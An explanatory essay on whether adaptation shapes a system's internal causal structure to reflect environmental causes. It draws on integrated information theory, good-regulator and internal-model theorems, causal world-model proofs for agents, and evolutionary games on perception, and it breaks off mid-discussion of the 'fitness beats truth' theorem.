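# Does Adaptation Make a System's Internal Organisation Reflect Its Environment?

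## The claim, its terms and the steps of the argument

Every animal lives among more things than its nervous system can tell apart. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and feeds on bacteria in rotting fruit and other decaying plants, has 302 neurons in its common hermaphrodite form. It lives among thousands of kinds of microbe, as well as fungi that trap worms, and all of them leak chemicals into their surroundings. Its nervous system is too small for a separate response to each of these, let alone to every combination of them. Instead, the worm has a short list of sensitivities. One pair of its neurons responds strongly to diacetyl, a buttery-smelling compound that some edible bacteria release, and a worm that smells it crawls towards the source.

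Biologists explain such a list by adaptation, meaning change through evolution, development or learning that makes a system do better in its environment. A stronger claim is that adaptation also organises the inside of the system, so that most of the internal distinctions a small nervous system can make correspond to environmental causes that matter for its survival. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, give this claim its most exact recent form. Working within integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, they propose a quantity called matching as a sign of adaptation. Matching is roughly how much more varied the internal structures triggered by an environment's stimuli are than those triggered by random stimuli.

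They present the idea as something one "can expect" of systems that must cope with complex environments. They do so at the end of a demonstration on two networks they had wired by hand, so nothing in it adapted to anything. The expectation may well be right, but it needs an argument and then evidence, and both depend on what its terms mean.

### Stimuli and causal features

Mayner and colleagues divide the world into a system and its environment, which is everything else. The sensory interface is the part of the environment that acts directly on the system, and a stimulus is the state of that interface at a given moment. The system's next state depends only on its present state and the stimulus. If the system is the whole worm, the interface is roughly the film of fluid that touches its skin and nerve endings. A bacterium two millimetres away can affect the worm only through molecules that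 reach this film.

The boundary between system and environment depends on what an investigator chooses as the system. If the system is a region of the cerebral cortex, the eyes are part of the environment, and the nerve cells that send signals to the region are its interface.

A causal feature is a process in the environment that makes some patterns of stimuli occur more often than they would by chance, that is, if every possible stimulus were equally likely. A row of eight sensors, each on or off, has 256 possible stimuli, so by chance each would occur once in 256 times on average. Mayner and colleagues simulate an environment with a generator that switches on three neighbouring sensors at a random place in such a row. The generator is a causal feature because it makes patterns with three neighbouring sensors on occur far more often than they would by chance.

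They then replace that generator with one that switches on only two neighbouring sensors, so the environment now has two generators of pairs. Occasionally the two pairs overlap by one sensor, and three in a row light up. Nothing in this second environment generates triples, so the triple is a coincidence, although it is still more common than it would be in pure noise. The stimulus is identical in both environments, and a system in the same state would respond to it in the same way. If a pattern occurs more often than it would by chance, that is therefore only a clue to a cause.

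### Units, distinctions and complexes

IIT identifies an experience with the causal structure that a system has for itself. The theory is contested. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* discusses critics including functionalists (who identify a mental state with what it does), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (who argued that the theory would make large, simple grids highly conscious) and the philosopher John Searle. The argument about adaptation depends only on the theory's way of analysing causes inside a system, so a reader who rejects the identity with experience can still ask whether adaptation shapes the causal structure.

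The analysis in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) starts from units, such as neurons or logic gates, each with at least two states. An investigator sets the units to every possible joint state in turn and records how probable each next state is. For three on/off units, this gives a table of eight rows and eight columns. The investigator sets the states instead of only watching because two units may switch on together when a third drives them both. Setting one of them directly shows whether it affects the other.

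A distinction is a set of units in a state, together with the cause and the effect it specifies within the system. "Specify" is a technical word: the present state of the set raises the probability of one particular earlier state, and of one particular later state, of some units in the system. Take two units, A and B, each of which copies the other at every step, with A now on and B off. Because A is on, B is certain to be on next. The strength of this effect is

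$$\varphi = p \log_2 \frac{p}{p_0}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the effect given the present state, and $p_0$ is its probability once the investigator has cut the connection and put noise in its place. Here $p$ is 1 and $p_0$ is one half, so the effect has a strength of 1. Looking backwards gives the same answer, since A can be on now only if B was on a step ago. The lower of the two values, for cause and for effect, is the integrated information of the distinction. So A in its present state forms a distinction with a value of 1, and by the same reasoning so does B.

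A set counts only if it is irreducible, meaning that every way of dividing it loses some of what it does as a whole. The pair AB does not count, because separating A's influence on B from B's influence on A changes no probability, so $p$ equals $p_0$ and the logarithm is zero. The two units together do nothing beyond what each does alone.

Applied to whole systems, the same test identifies the complex, a set of units whose causal power over itself is more irreducible than that of any set overlapping it. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three noisy units, a, B and C, where a small letter means off and a capital means on. Unit a alone scores 0.06, all three together score 0.13, and aB scores 0.17, so aB is the complex and C is part of its background. The complex has three distinctions, because a, B and the pair aB each specify an irreducible cause and effect. The distinctions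 of a and aB constrain the same unit to be in the same state, and such an overlap is called a relation. All the distinctions and relations of a system in a given state make up its cause-effect structure. Papers from before 2020 use older terms. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, write "concept" for a distinction and "conceptual structure" for the whole.

A system can have far more distinctions than units, up to $2^n - 1$ for $n$ units. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, give maximums of 3 distinctions and 7 relations for two units, and 15 distinctions and 32,767 relations for four. Actual networks can have far fewer distinctions than the maximum. A six-unit lattice that Albantakis and colleagues analysed had 24 out of a possible 63.

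The scarce internal resources are units, wiring and energy. The distinctions built on them share units, so a change to one connection may alter many distinctions at once. No process can therefore assign distinctions to causes one at a time, although the word "allocate", which Mayner and colleagues use, might suggest otherwise.

### The argument

Mayner and colleagues state their conclusion in a couple of sentences. With the premises it needs written out, the reasoning runs as follows.

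1. A system has limited units, connections, energy and time, so it cannot respond differently to every difference in its environment.
2. The environment contains causal features, which make some stimuli commoner than chance would.
3. Some of these causes bear on survival and reproduction. Certain bacteria nourish the worm and others poison it.
4. Systems that respond differently to these causes can act better. A worm that crawls towards food eats more than one that wanders.
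5. Selection, development and learning keep the connections that help and lose many of those that do not.
6. So the system's distinctions go preferentially to the causes that matter.

Few people would dispute the premises about the environment. The argument is harder to defend where it moves from better action to lasting connections, and then from those connections to distinctions in IIT's sense.

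Evolution, development and learning shape a system's internal organisation in different ways. Evolution works over generations and changes what offspring inherit: the kinds of sensory cell, the plan by which the nervous system grows, and the rules by which its connections later change. In *C. elegans*, evolution accounts for most of the organisation, since the wiring differs little between individuals. Development takes days in the worm and years in a human being. In large brains, Mayner and colleagues describe it as a set of intertwined processes in which connections grow and die back, driven partly by spontaneous activity, partly by regularities in the input and partly by the animal's own exploration. Development can fit a nervous system to surroundings that vary from one generation to the next, which inheritance alone would do badly.

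Learning adjusts existing connections within minutes or hours and continues throughout life. For example, a worm that has fallen ill from eating a harmful strain of *Pseudomonas* later avoids its smell. Mayner and colleagues also hypothesise that the brain weakens connections during sleep if they had been strengthened by coincidence.

Only evolution depends directly on survival. Synapses cannot detect how many offspring an animal will leave, so development and learning rely on how often inputs arrive together and on signals of reward or salience, which themselves evolved. How often a cause occurs need not match how important it is. Its frequency can shape a nervous system directly, but its importance does so only through selection or through signals that selection has shaped.

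### Where the argument could fail

Selection acts on what an animal does and affects its internal structure only indirectly, and very different structures can produce the same behaviour. Albantakis and colleagues show this with three circuits that count coins at a tollbooth and open the gate after the eighth. Each circuit has three on/off units and passes through an equivalent cycle of eight overall states. The circuits differ only in how their units act on one another. Integrated information, summed over all distinctions and relations, is 21.01 for one circuit and 3.64 for another. The third circuit is not a complex, because one of its units affects the other two but is not affected by them, so the circuit splits into two small complexes. Selection for correct counting would favour all three circuits equally.

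Any network with feedback loops can, in principle, be replaced by a feed-forward one (in which signals travel one way only) that behaves identically, and a purely feed-forward network has no integrated information as a whole. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this equivalence to argue against IIT. Their "unfolding argument" is that if behaviour cannot distinguish the two networks, a theory that calls one conscious and the other not is either wrong or untestable. Tononi and Boly reply that this assumes consciousness is a matter of function, which they deny. Their reply may save IIT as a theory of consciousness, but it doesn't help the argument about adaptation, because selection acts on function.

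Tononi and Boly have a better answer to that difficulty, based on the scarcity in the opening premise. They argue that an integrated network can perform more functions than a modular one with the same number of units, so limits on energy, wiring and time should favour integration. They cite simulations of simple evolving animals in support. If they are right, scarcity allows selection to act on internal structure, but only to a limited extent. The tollbooth circuits all have three units, so selection for fewer units cannot favour one over another, and it is unclear whether limits on wiring would.

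A system can also adapt to correlations that don't reflect causes. The row of three sensors that two overlapping pairs produce is an example, and Mayner and colleagues accept that a learning brain will inevitably strengthen some coincidences that no process in the environment causes. They add that many of these arise from the brain's own activity rather than from the senses. This may not matter much for fitness, because a worm that follows a reliable correlate of food eats as well as one that tracks the food itself, as long as the correlation holds. But it does matter for the argument's conclusion, which is about causes.

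The causes an animal meets most often are also not always the ones that matter most to its survival. A worm may meet a trapping fungus only once, because the first encounter can kill it. Learning from repeated coincidences gives most weight to whatever repeats, so it can't prepare the worm for that encounter. Only inherited structure could help here, and it would have to persist despite everything that daily experience reinforces.

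Finally, the environment may change. A nervous system fits the surroundings in which its ancestors bred and it grew up, and these may no longer exist. Faster learning lets a system adjust to new regularities sooner, but it also makes the system adjust quickly to chance patterns. Mayner and colleagues themselves describe the environment as highly non-stationary, and give this as one reason why it is hard to find reliable counterparts in the environment for what a system perceives.

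### Tuning and distinctions

Most evidence about how sensory systems fit their environments concerns tuning, which is how strongly a neuron responds to each of a range of stimuli. Experimenters measure tuning by presenting the stimuli and recording from the cell, so it describes a relation between the outside world and one neuron. A distinction is a relation between units inside the system, and it may belong to a single cell, a pair or a larger group. Identifying a distinction requires knowing how the state of those units affects the rest of the system and how the rest of the system affects it, which a tuning curve doesn't show.

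Neurons can respond to stimuli without contributing to a cause-effect structure. Every neuron in a feed-forward network may be sharply tuned to some feature of the world, but the network as a whole has no cause-effect structure. Mayner and colleagues make a similar point about the retina, whose responses to stimuli they set aside because they think its organisation cannot support consciousness. Even inside a complex, a group of neurons activated by a stimulus contributes no distinction if the group's cause and effect are reducible or conflict with those of the complex as a whole. A system can also have distinctions that nothing outside is triggering. One of Mayner and colleagues' networks still had more than a hundred when it was cut off from all input and every unit was off.

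A network's activity also doesn't determine its cause-effect structure. Mayner and colleagues presented the same stimulus to two networks with the same layout, and corresponding units responded identically. The cause-effect structures still differed, because some units in one network would have responded to other inputs differently from their counterparts in the other. Recording responses to many stimuli would have revealed this difference in tuning, but not how those units affect the rest of the network.

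An investigator can determine the cause-effect structure from the pattern of activity if the wiring stays fixed and they know which units form the complex, the spatial and temporal scale at which those units operate, and how each one works. Nobody has this knowledge for a brain. A change in tuning does show that something within the circuit or upstream of it has changed, usually connections. This supports the premise that adaptation keeps some connections and discards others, but it is at best indirect evidence for the conclusion about distinctions.

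### Three things "reflects" can mean

The conclusion that a system's organisation "reflects" its environment is loosely worded. "Reflects" can mean at least three relations, and a finding may establish one of them without showing whether the others hold.

The weakest relation is correlation, in which a state of some units occurs together with a cause more often than it would if the two were independent. Neither has to affect the other, because something else may produce both.

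Reliable triggering is stronger. Mayner and colleagues measure it, for a given stimulus, with the triggering coefficient, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the stimulus brought about the state of a set of units. Let $p$ be the probability of that state given the stimulus, and $q$ its average probability over all possible stimuli, each counted equally. Then

$$t = \frac{\log_2 (p/q)}{\log_2 (1/q)}$$

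with $t$ set to zero when the stimulus makes the state less likely. If a unit is on for half of all stimuli, and a particular stimulus turns it on three times out of four, $t$ is about 0.58; if that stimulus turns it on every time, $t$ is 1. The coefficient links the units to the stimulus at the interface. It says nothing about what produced the stimulus, so a row of three sensors gets the same value whether a generator of threes or two overlapping pairs lit it up. To say that a *cause* reliably triggers a state, one also needs the step from the cause to the stimulus.

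Representation also requires the state to be about the cause, and most philosophers would add that it must be possible for the state to be mistaken. Mayner and colleagues say that a percept can represent something only if the environment contains a causal feature for it to refer to. But on their view the percept's meaning lies in the cause-effect structure, not in that feature, and would be the same in a dream. They therefore compare the relation between an experience and the environment to an adaptation, an interpretation that works well enough. Tononi and Boly say that a high degree of matching does not imply true knowledge of what is out there, and they give beauty as an example of something people perceive even though no single process in the world corresponds to it.

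A laboratory experiment shows how correlation, triggering and representation differ. An experimenter puts a drop of pure diacetyl on a dish with no bacteria, and the worm crawls to the drop. The diacetyl triggers the worm's diacetyl-sensitive neurons as reliably as ever, but in this dish their activity no longer correlates with food. Whether the worm has misrepresented its surroundings depends on whether those neurons stood for food or only for diacetyl, and recordings of them would look the same either way. If the six-step argument works, it shows that the important causes trigger the system's internal distinctions, and that the system has those distinctions because being triggered this way helped it. It does not by itself show that the distinctions represent those causes.

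## Proofs that good control requires a model of the environment

Since 1970, researchers in cybernetics, control theory and artificial intelligence have tried to prove that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. This claim is close to the argument's step from better action to matching internal organisation. A strong enough proof would show that selection for good behaviour also selects for the right internal structure. Whether a proof is strong enough depends on its definition of a model, and on whether that model is part of the system or only something an observer can infer from the system's behaviour.

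### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made the best-known attempt. In their set-up a disturbance acts on a system, a regulator responds, and the system and regulator together determine an outcome. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The wind and the angle of the bird's flight are disturbances, the regulator is the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They count regulation as good if the outcome varies as little as possible, and they measure the variation by entropy:

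$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z) \log_2 p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$. If the outcome is always the same, the entropy is zero.

Suppose a fish has to face upstream to feed. An eddy turns it clockwise from upstream by zero, one, two or three quarter-turns, each equally often, and the fish can then turn itself clockwise by any of the same amounts. If it always makes the same turn, it ends up facing each of the four directions a quarter of the time, and the entropy of its final direction is 2 bits. If it completes the circle every time (three quarter-turns after one, two after two, one after three), it always faces upstream and the entropy is zero.

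Now suppose that after a half-turn the fish completes the circle only half the time and otherwise stops a quarter-turn short. It then faces upstream seven times out of eight, and the entropy rises to 0.54 bits. Conant and Ashby's proof generalises this example. If two possible responses to the same state led to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by choosing the response with the likelier outcome more often, so it would not be optimal. An optimal regulator's possible responses to a given state therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one without raising the entropy, which leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system.

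Conant and Ashby call this rule a model. They grant that a regulator without such a rule may do equally well, but it would be more complicated than it needs to be. They conclude that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

A model in this sense can be very simple. The fish's rule is a list with four entries, which four separate reflexes could carry out, each joining one sensor to one movement. With no feedback between them, the reflexes would have no cause-effect structure as a whole. The rule need not even distinguish between disturbances. If the fish could wedge itself into a crevice that always left it facing upstream, the best rule would be to do so after every eddy, and this constant response would also count as a model. Low entropy also does not guarantee a good result, since a fish that always ended up facing downstream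 would have zero entropy too.

The theorem therefore establishes a regularity in the regulator's behaviour but not how the regulator is organised internally. The proof assumes that the regulator performs optimally and knows the state of its surroundings perfectly. No animal meets either condition, but even one that met both could rely on reflexes alone.

In a less famous part of the same paper, Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that react to an error from those that react to its cause before the error occurs. When icy air blows over a cow, they write, its brain temperature rises without first falling, because the skin detects the cold and the body makes more heat before the blood cools. They believe that higher animals have evolved towards this kind of control, since a regulator that waits for errors can never remove them all. If so, being sensitive to causes is an advantage, although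 a sensor in the skin can provide that sensitivity without any elaborate organisation behind it.

### Models that an observer attributes

Living things mostly regulate their own bodies, and they see only part of their surroundings. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers both facts. An observer chooses a "good set" of joint states of agent and environment, such as all those in which the agent's temperature is within safe limits. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty region $R$ that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. When the agent is in internal state $x$, the observer can then treat it as believing that the environment is in one of the states

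$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

that is, one of those that can occur together with $x$ inside the region. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as sensory input arrives: each new belief allows every state that the old belief, the action and the input leave possible, though it may forget some detail.

The conditions are easy to satisfy. The agent need not be optimal or see everything, and any animal that keeps its body within limits comes close to qualifying while it lives. A doorstop also qualifies, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief" is that the world is somewhere in $R$, whatever happens. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue because the detective's internal state and the case closely affect each other. They cannot yet measure where a system lies between the two.

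They also say explicitly that the model depends on the observer as much as on the agent. The patterns in the agent's behaviour that allow this interpretation are real, but another observer could choose a different good set and attribute different beliefs. In IIT, distinctions are supposed to exist for the system itself, regardless of who observes it. A theorem about the beliefs an observer may attribute to a system cannot show that the system has those beliefs.

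### Limited memory and varied goals

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), a post on the online forum LessWrong, rules out the reflexes and the doorstop by limiting the regulator's memory and making its task uncertain. It first corrects a hidden assumption in the 1970 proof, that the regulator can respond directly to the state of the system. When the regulator has only evidence about that state, the simplest optimal regulator behaves as though it had first worked out how probable each state was. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extends the theorem to outcomes that are partly random. But behaving as though it had worked out these probabilities doesn't show that a regulator has done so internally.

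The main repair gives the regulator its information in two rounds. The regulator first receives evidence $X$ about a state $S$ and keeps only a memory $M$ of that evidence. It then receives a second input $Y$, which determines what it has to achieve, and acts on $M$ and $Y$ together. Suppose the fish feels the eddy and learns its task only a moment later. If the task is always to lie along the current, facing either way, the fish needs to remember only whether the eddy turned it by an odd or even number of quarter-turns, which takes one bit. If it must sometimes face upstream, it has to remember which of the four possible turns occurred, which takes two bits.

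Wentworth's condition is that the tasks are varied enough. Whenever two pieces of evidence make different states probable, there must be at least one task for which they call for different actions. A memory that treated the two alike would fail at that task. A memory that separated pieces of evidence with the same implications for $S$ would waste space. So an optimal regulator with the smallest possible memory satisfies

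$$M(x) = M(x') \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x')$$

and its memory holds exactly what the evidence implies about the state, with nothing left over.

This memory is inside the regulator, so the result fits the argument better than the theorem it repairs. When the tasks are less varied, the same reasoning implies that a memory under pressure to be small will merge any differences that never affect what the regulator should do. This is close to the idea that scarce internal states are used for the differences that matter. But the result determines only which differences the memory preserves, not how it encodes them, so six cells that form a tight feedback loop could store the same thing as six that don't.

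Animals often have to remember something before they know what they will need it for, and nervous tissue uses a lot of energy. But they don't meet the requirement in Wentworth's theorem that behaviour be exactly optimal with no wasted memory, and Wentworth doesn't prove a version for animals whose behaviour is good but not optimal.

### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, a result from control engineering, goes further in describing the controller's internal structure. B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham proved it in the 1970s for linear systems, in which responses are proportional to their causes. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) restates it for systems in general.

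On a long, steady uphill slope, a car's cruise control must supply extra throttle to hold the set speed. If the controller responded only to the present error in speed, the extra throttle would vanish as soon as the error did, and the car would slow down. So the controller adds up past errors and stores the total, which maintains the extra throttle when the error is zero. The stored total represents the slope. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls like a tide, a controller would need an internal oscillation with the same period.

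Wonham's version has four conditions:

- Whatever state it starts in, the whole system settles into a pattern that the outside process drives.
- The error is then exactly zero.
- The outside process influences the controller only through the error.
- Different states of the outside process would leave different traces in the controller.

Once the error is zero, the controller receives no more news from outside, yet it must keep in step. Let $f$ take the outside process from one state $e$ to the next, let $g(e)$ be the controller's state at that moment, and let $h$ take the controller from one state to the next when the error is zero. Wonham proves that

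$$h(g(e)) = g(f(e))$$

and that $g$ never gives the same controller state for two outside states. The controller's states therefore follow one another exactly as the outside states do. Wonham also argues that the third condition is unavoidable if regulation must remain perfect while the details of the world, the controller and the thing it controls all vary.

Here the model is a property of the system's own dynamics and doesn't depend on an observer attributing it. But it is defined by the order in which the system's overall states follow one another. The three tollbooth circuits share that order, so a controller could satisfy the principle with any of their designs.

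The conditions also fit animals poorly. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues stress in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) that the controller must not affect the outside process and must fully observe what it controls. But an animal usually does affect its surroundings, since prey run away from it and its food runs out. Baltieri and colleagues also show that one can describe such a controller as reasoning about the world, but the reasoning is very simple because no observation ever changes what the controller expects.

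In biology, the principle works best for narrow physiological tasks. Researchers have used it to study how organisms as small as bacteria return to the same baseline after a lasting change in conditions. Their internal model may be no more detailed than the one in the cruise control. The stored total there is the same for a slope as for a steady headwind that slows the car equally, so the controller can compensate perfectly for a disturbance without identifying its cause.

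### Agents that survive changes in their world

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to keep choosing well when the workings of its environment change. They model the environment as a causal network of variables, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable's probabilities depend on its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility (a score) that depends on the decision and the state of the network. The decision changes nothing in the network. The agent's regret, $\delta$, is the average utility of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's own policy.

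The experimenter may then fix any variable at a value, shift it, flip it, or choose at random between such changes, which Richens and Everitt call local interventions. The agent learns which change the experimenter has made but cannot practise beforehand, and its regret must stay within the limit $\delta$ after every change. The task must also have no single policy that is best in all environments.

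For almost all tasks of this kind, someone who knows the agent's utility function and sees its choices after each change can reconstruct the causal network of all variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. The reconstruction is exact if the agent has no regret. When regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate network can choose well after any such change.

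The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches actions. Imagine a blackbird that can dig in a lawn or go to a feeder. Digging is worth 1 if there are earthworms near the surface and 0 if there are not, and the feeder is always worth 0.5. An observer wants to know the probability $p$ that watering the lawn brings earthworms up. The observer sets up a lottery and tells the bird the odds: with probability $q$ someone waters the lawn, and otherwise someone removes the earthworms. Digging is then worth $qp$ on average, so a bird without regret switches from the feeder to the lawn when $q$ passes $0.5/p$. If the bird switches at 0.625, the observer can infer that $p$ is 0.8.

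A second lottery, between keeping the lawn dry and putting earthworms at the surface, gives the corresponding probability for a dry lawn. If that probability is 0.1, water must bring earthworms up, because the observer controlled the water rather than just noticing a correlation. A bird with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between 0.56 and 0.69, so the observer could only narrow $p$ to between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt repeat this procedure backwards along the arrows, starting with the variables that directly affect the utility, then moving to their causes, and then to the causes of those.

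The theorem suits the argument about adaptation well because the recovered network contains causes, not just correlations, and only causes that affect the agent's utility. It includes rare causes, since the experimenter may make them common. To survive such a change, an agent would need to know about the trapping fungus before encountering it.

Richens and Everitt write that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which means that anyone with the policy could work out the model. The theorem doesn't locate the network inside the agent. An agent that looked up each choice in an enormous table would satisfy it as well as one whose parts corresponded to the variables. Limited storage is a good reason to doubt that a real agent uses such a table. With twenty on/off variables, each of which the experimenter can leave alone, fix on, fix off or flip, there are about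 a trillion combinations, not counting lotteries. A small brain that coped with all of them would need something more compact. But the theorem doesn't establish this, and a compact store could still be feed-forward.

No animal has faced changes to every variable that affects it, though its ancestors survived some, such as droughts and new predators. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes have learned part of the network, but they don't prove it. Their result also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excludes most animal behaviour. A blackbird that digs up earthworms, for example, leaves fewer behind. A follow-up paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment.

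### Agents that pursue many goals

An agent may also need a model because its goals vary while the world stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see and reach. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. Each goal the agent receives is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

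The observer's method is again to offer a choice. Suppose a squirrel's leap between two branches succeeds with probability $P$, and the squirrel must make the leap many times. It can aim either for at most $r$ successes or for more than $r$, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. As the observer raises $r$, a good agent switches from the second goal to the first when $r$ passes the typical number of successes, and this point reveals $P$. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

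$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent that handles goals of depth 101 with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 when the true probability is one half. When the true probability is 0.01, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability. So the agent may know almost nothing about rare events, even though some of them can be fatal.

In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered accurate probabilities from trained agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

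Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The model also contains less causal information than the one in the earlier theorem. It gives the probability of what follows each action, but usually doesn't show which of two simultaneous events caused the other.

They suggest that the risk of death could have led animals to develop such models, since an animal that gets only one attempt must already know enough to succeed. This is plausible for animals with many needs and flexible ways of meeting them. A rat that is hungry in the morning and thirsty in the afternoon may use the same knowledge of its burrow to meet both needs, although we wouldn't expect it to complete a hundred sub-goals in a row.

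In the same paper, however, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal that depends only on the next step even if nothing about the probabilities in its environment can be inferred from its choices. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best. A simple animal, such as a worm that follows a smell by turning whenever the smell weakens, is close to being such an agent, so its success at finding food is no evidence that it contains a model of where food comes from.

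## Evolutionary games in which useful perception beats accurate perception

If an animal needs to know only which action is best, selection might favour perceptions that show what things are worth to it over perceptions that show what those things are like. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman built his interface theory of perception on this idea. The theory holds that perceptions need not resemble anything in the world, and in general don't. Hoffman compares them to the icons on a computer desktop, which help people use the machine by hiding its inner workings. (The "interface" here is the set of perceptions, not the sensory interface.) If the theory is right, a system's internal organisation may reflect payoffs but little about their causes.

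### Two ways to sort six depths

A hypothetical wading bird fishes in pools with six possible depths, 1 to 6, all equally common. Fishing at these depths yields 0, 4, 8, 8, 4 and 0 units of food, because the shallowest water holds no fish and the deepest is out of the bird's reach. The bird compares two pools, whose depths are independent, and goes to one. Its eyes can sort depths into only two categories.

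Suppose the categories separate shallow sites (1 to 3) from deep ones (4 to 6). Shallow sites yield (0 + 4 + 8)/3 = 4 on average, and deep sites yield (8 + 4 + 0)/3 = 4. The bird therefore averages 4 whichever category it chooses, the same as if it chose sites at random.

Now suppose the eyes separate the middle depths, 3 and 4, from the rest. Middle sites pay 8, and the others pay (0 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2. The chance that neither site is in the middle is 4/6 × 4/6 = 4/9, which leaves a chance of 5/9 that at least one is. The bird's average earnings are

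$$\frac{5}{9}\times 8+\frac{4}{9}\times 2=\frac{48}{9}\approx 5.33$$

The first grouping preserves the order of the depths, since everything in one category is deeper than everything in the other. The second puts the shallowest and deepest water together. But a bird can improve on the first grouping's even split and still preserve the order by separating depths 1 and 2 from depths 3 to 6, which earns 4.67. Abandoning the order therefore adds only 0.67, half the difference between the first two groupings.

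A bird that saw the exact depth would get a payoff of 5.78, more than any of these. It would need about 2.58 bits of information per site instead of one, or 3.17 extra bits for the two sites. If the energy or time needed for each bit reduced the payoff by more than about 0.14, the bird with two categories would have the higher net payoff.

### Simulated contests

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, ran larger contests of this kind. Their simulated agents meet in random pairs and choose among three territories, each with an amount of food from 1 to 100. The payoff follows a bell curve that peaks at 50, and agents that earn more leave more offspring. Three strategies compete:

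- "Truth" sees the exact amount of food.
- The "critical realist" has three categories that preserve the order of the amounts.
- The "interface" strategy also has three categories, but it groups amounts by payoff, so very small and very large amounts look the same.

When there is no penalty for gathering information, the truth strategy earns the highest payoff. Against a critical realist it earns 65.7, compared with 63.2 for the interface strategy and 60.2 for another critical realist, and the ranking is the same against the other two opponents. The interface strategy earns the most once the penalty for truth's information exceeds about 4.3% of truth's average payoff. This threshold falls to 2.8% with thirty territories, and to 0.5% with thirty resources in each of three territories.

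Accurate perception therefore loses in these games because of the resources it uses. This is consistent with the argument about adaptation, which assumes that a system cannot respond to every difference. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) distinguish the amount of information from its usefulness, using an example with four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. A perceiver that has to report the first digit is always right if it separates 00 and 01 from 10 and 11, which takes one bit. If it instead merges 00 with 10 and identifies 01 and 11 individually, it has 1.5 bits but is right only 75% of the time. Splitting a category further never lowers the best possible score if the extra information uses no additional resources.

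The critical realist's defeat is more serious. This strategy has as many categories as the interface strategy and incurs the same penalties, so it loses only because its categories must follow the order of the amounts. Mark and colleagues conclude that selection can drive accurate perception to extinction, not that it always does. They also note that the odds in their simulated environment never change, whereas nature is always changing.

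Another of their results supports the argument about adaptation. When more food is always better, perceivers that sort food amounts into several ordered categories do best if the boundaries cluster near the high end of the scale. Evenly spaced boundaries would convey more about the amounts, but clustered ones help the perceiver tell good territories from very good ones.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

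In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021) set out to prove in general that useful perception beats accurate perception. They compare two strategies that receive the same percepts and know the same payoffs and probabilities. The Truth strategy finds the most probable state of the world behind each percept and picks the percept whose most probable state has the highest payoff. The Fitness-only strategy takes the probability-weighted average of the payoffs over all the states that could lie behind each percept and picks the percept with the highest average.

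In their example there are three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. The first makes up one seventh of the supply and the others three sevenths each. An animal senses only one of two signals, which we can think of as smells. The food worth 4 gives off the first smell three times out of four and the second smell otherwise. For the other two foods the proportions are reversed. The most probable food behind the first smell is the one worth 4, and behind the second it is the one worth 3, so Truth picks the first smell. The average payoffs are

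$$\frac{1\times 20+9\times 4+3\times 3}{13}=5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3\times 20+3\times 4+9\times 3}{15}=6.6$$

so Truth picks the worse smell every time, because it ignores the chance of finding the rare food worth 20.

The theorem covers all possible payoff functions and probabilities. With $n$ percepts, the chance that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least

$$\frac{n-3}{n-1}$$

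which is one third for four percepts and 98% for 101. The proof is short. Fitness-only always picks the highest average payoff, so Truth can at best match it. Truth might escape extinction only if both strategies prefer the same percept, and Prakash and colleagues put the chance of that at $2/(n-1)$. Their count treats the two preferences as unrelated. But if one state is by far the most probable behind each percept, that state also dominates the average, and the two strategies will usually choose alike.

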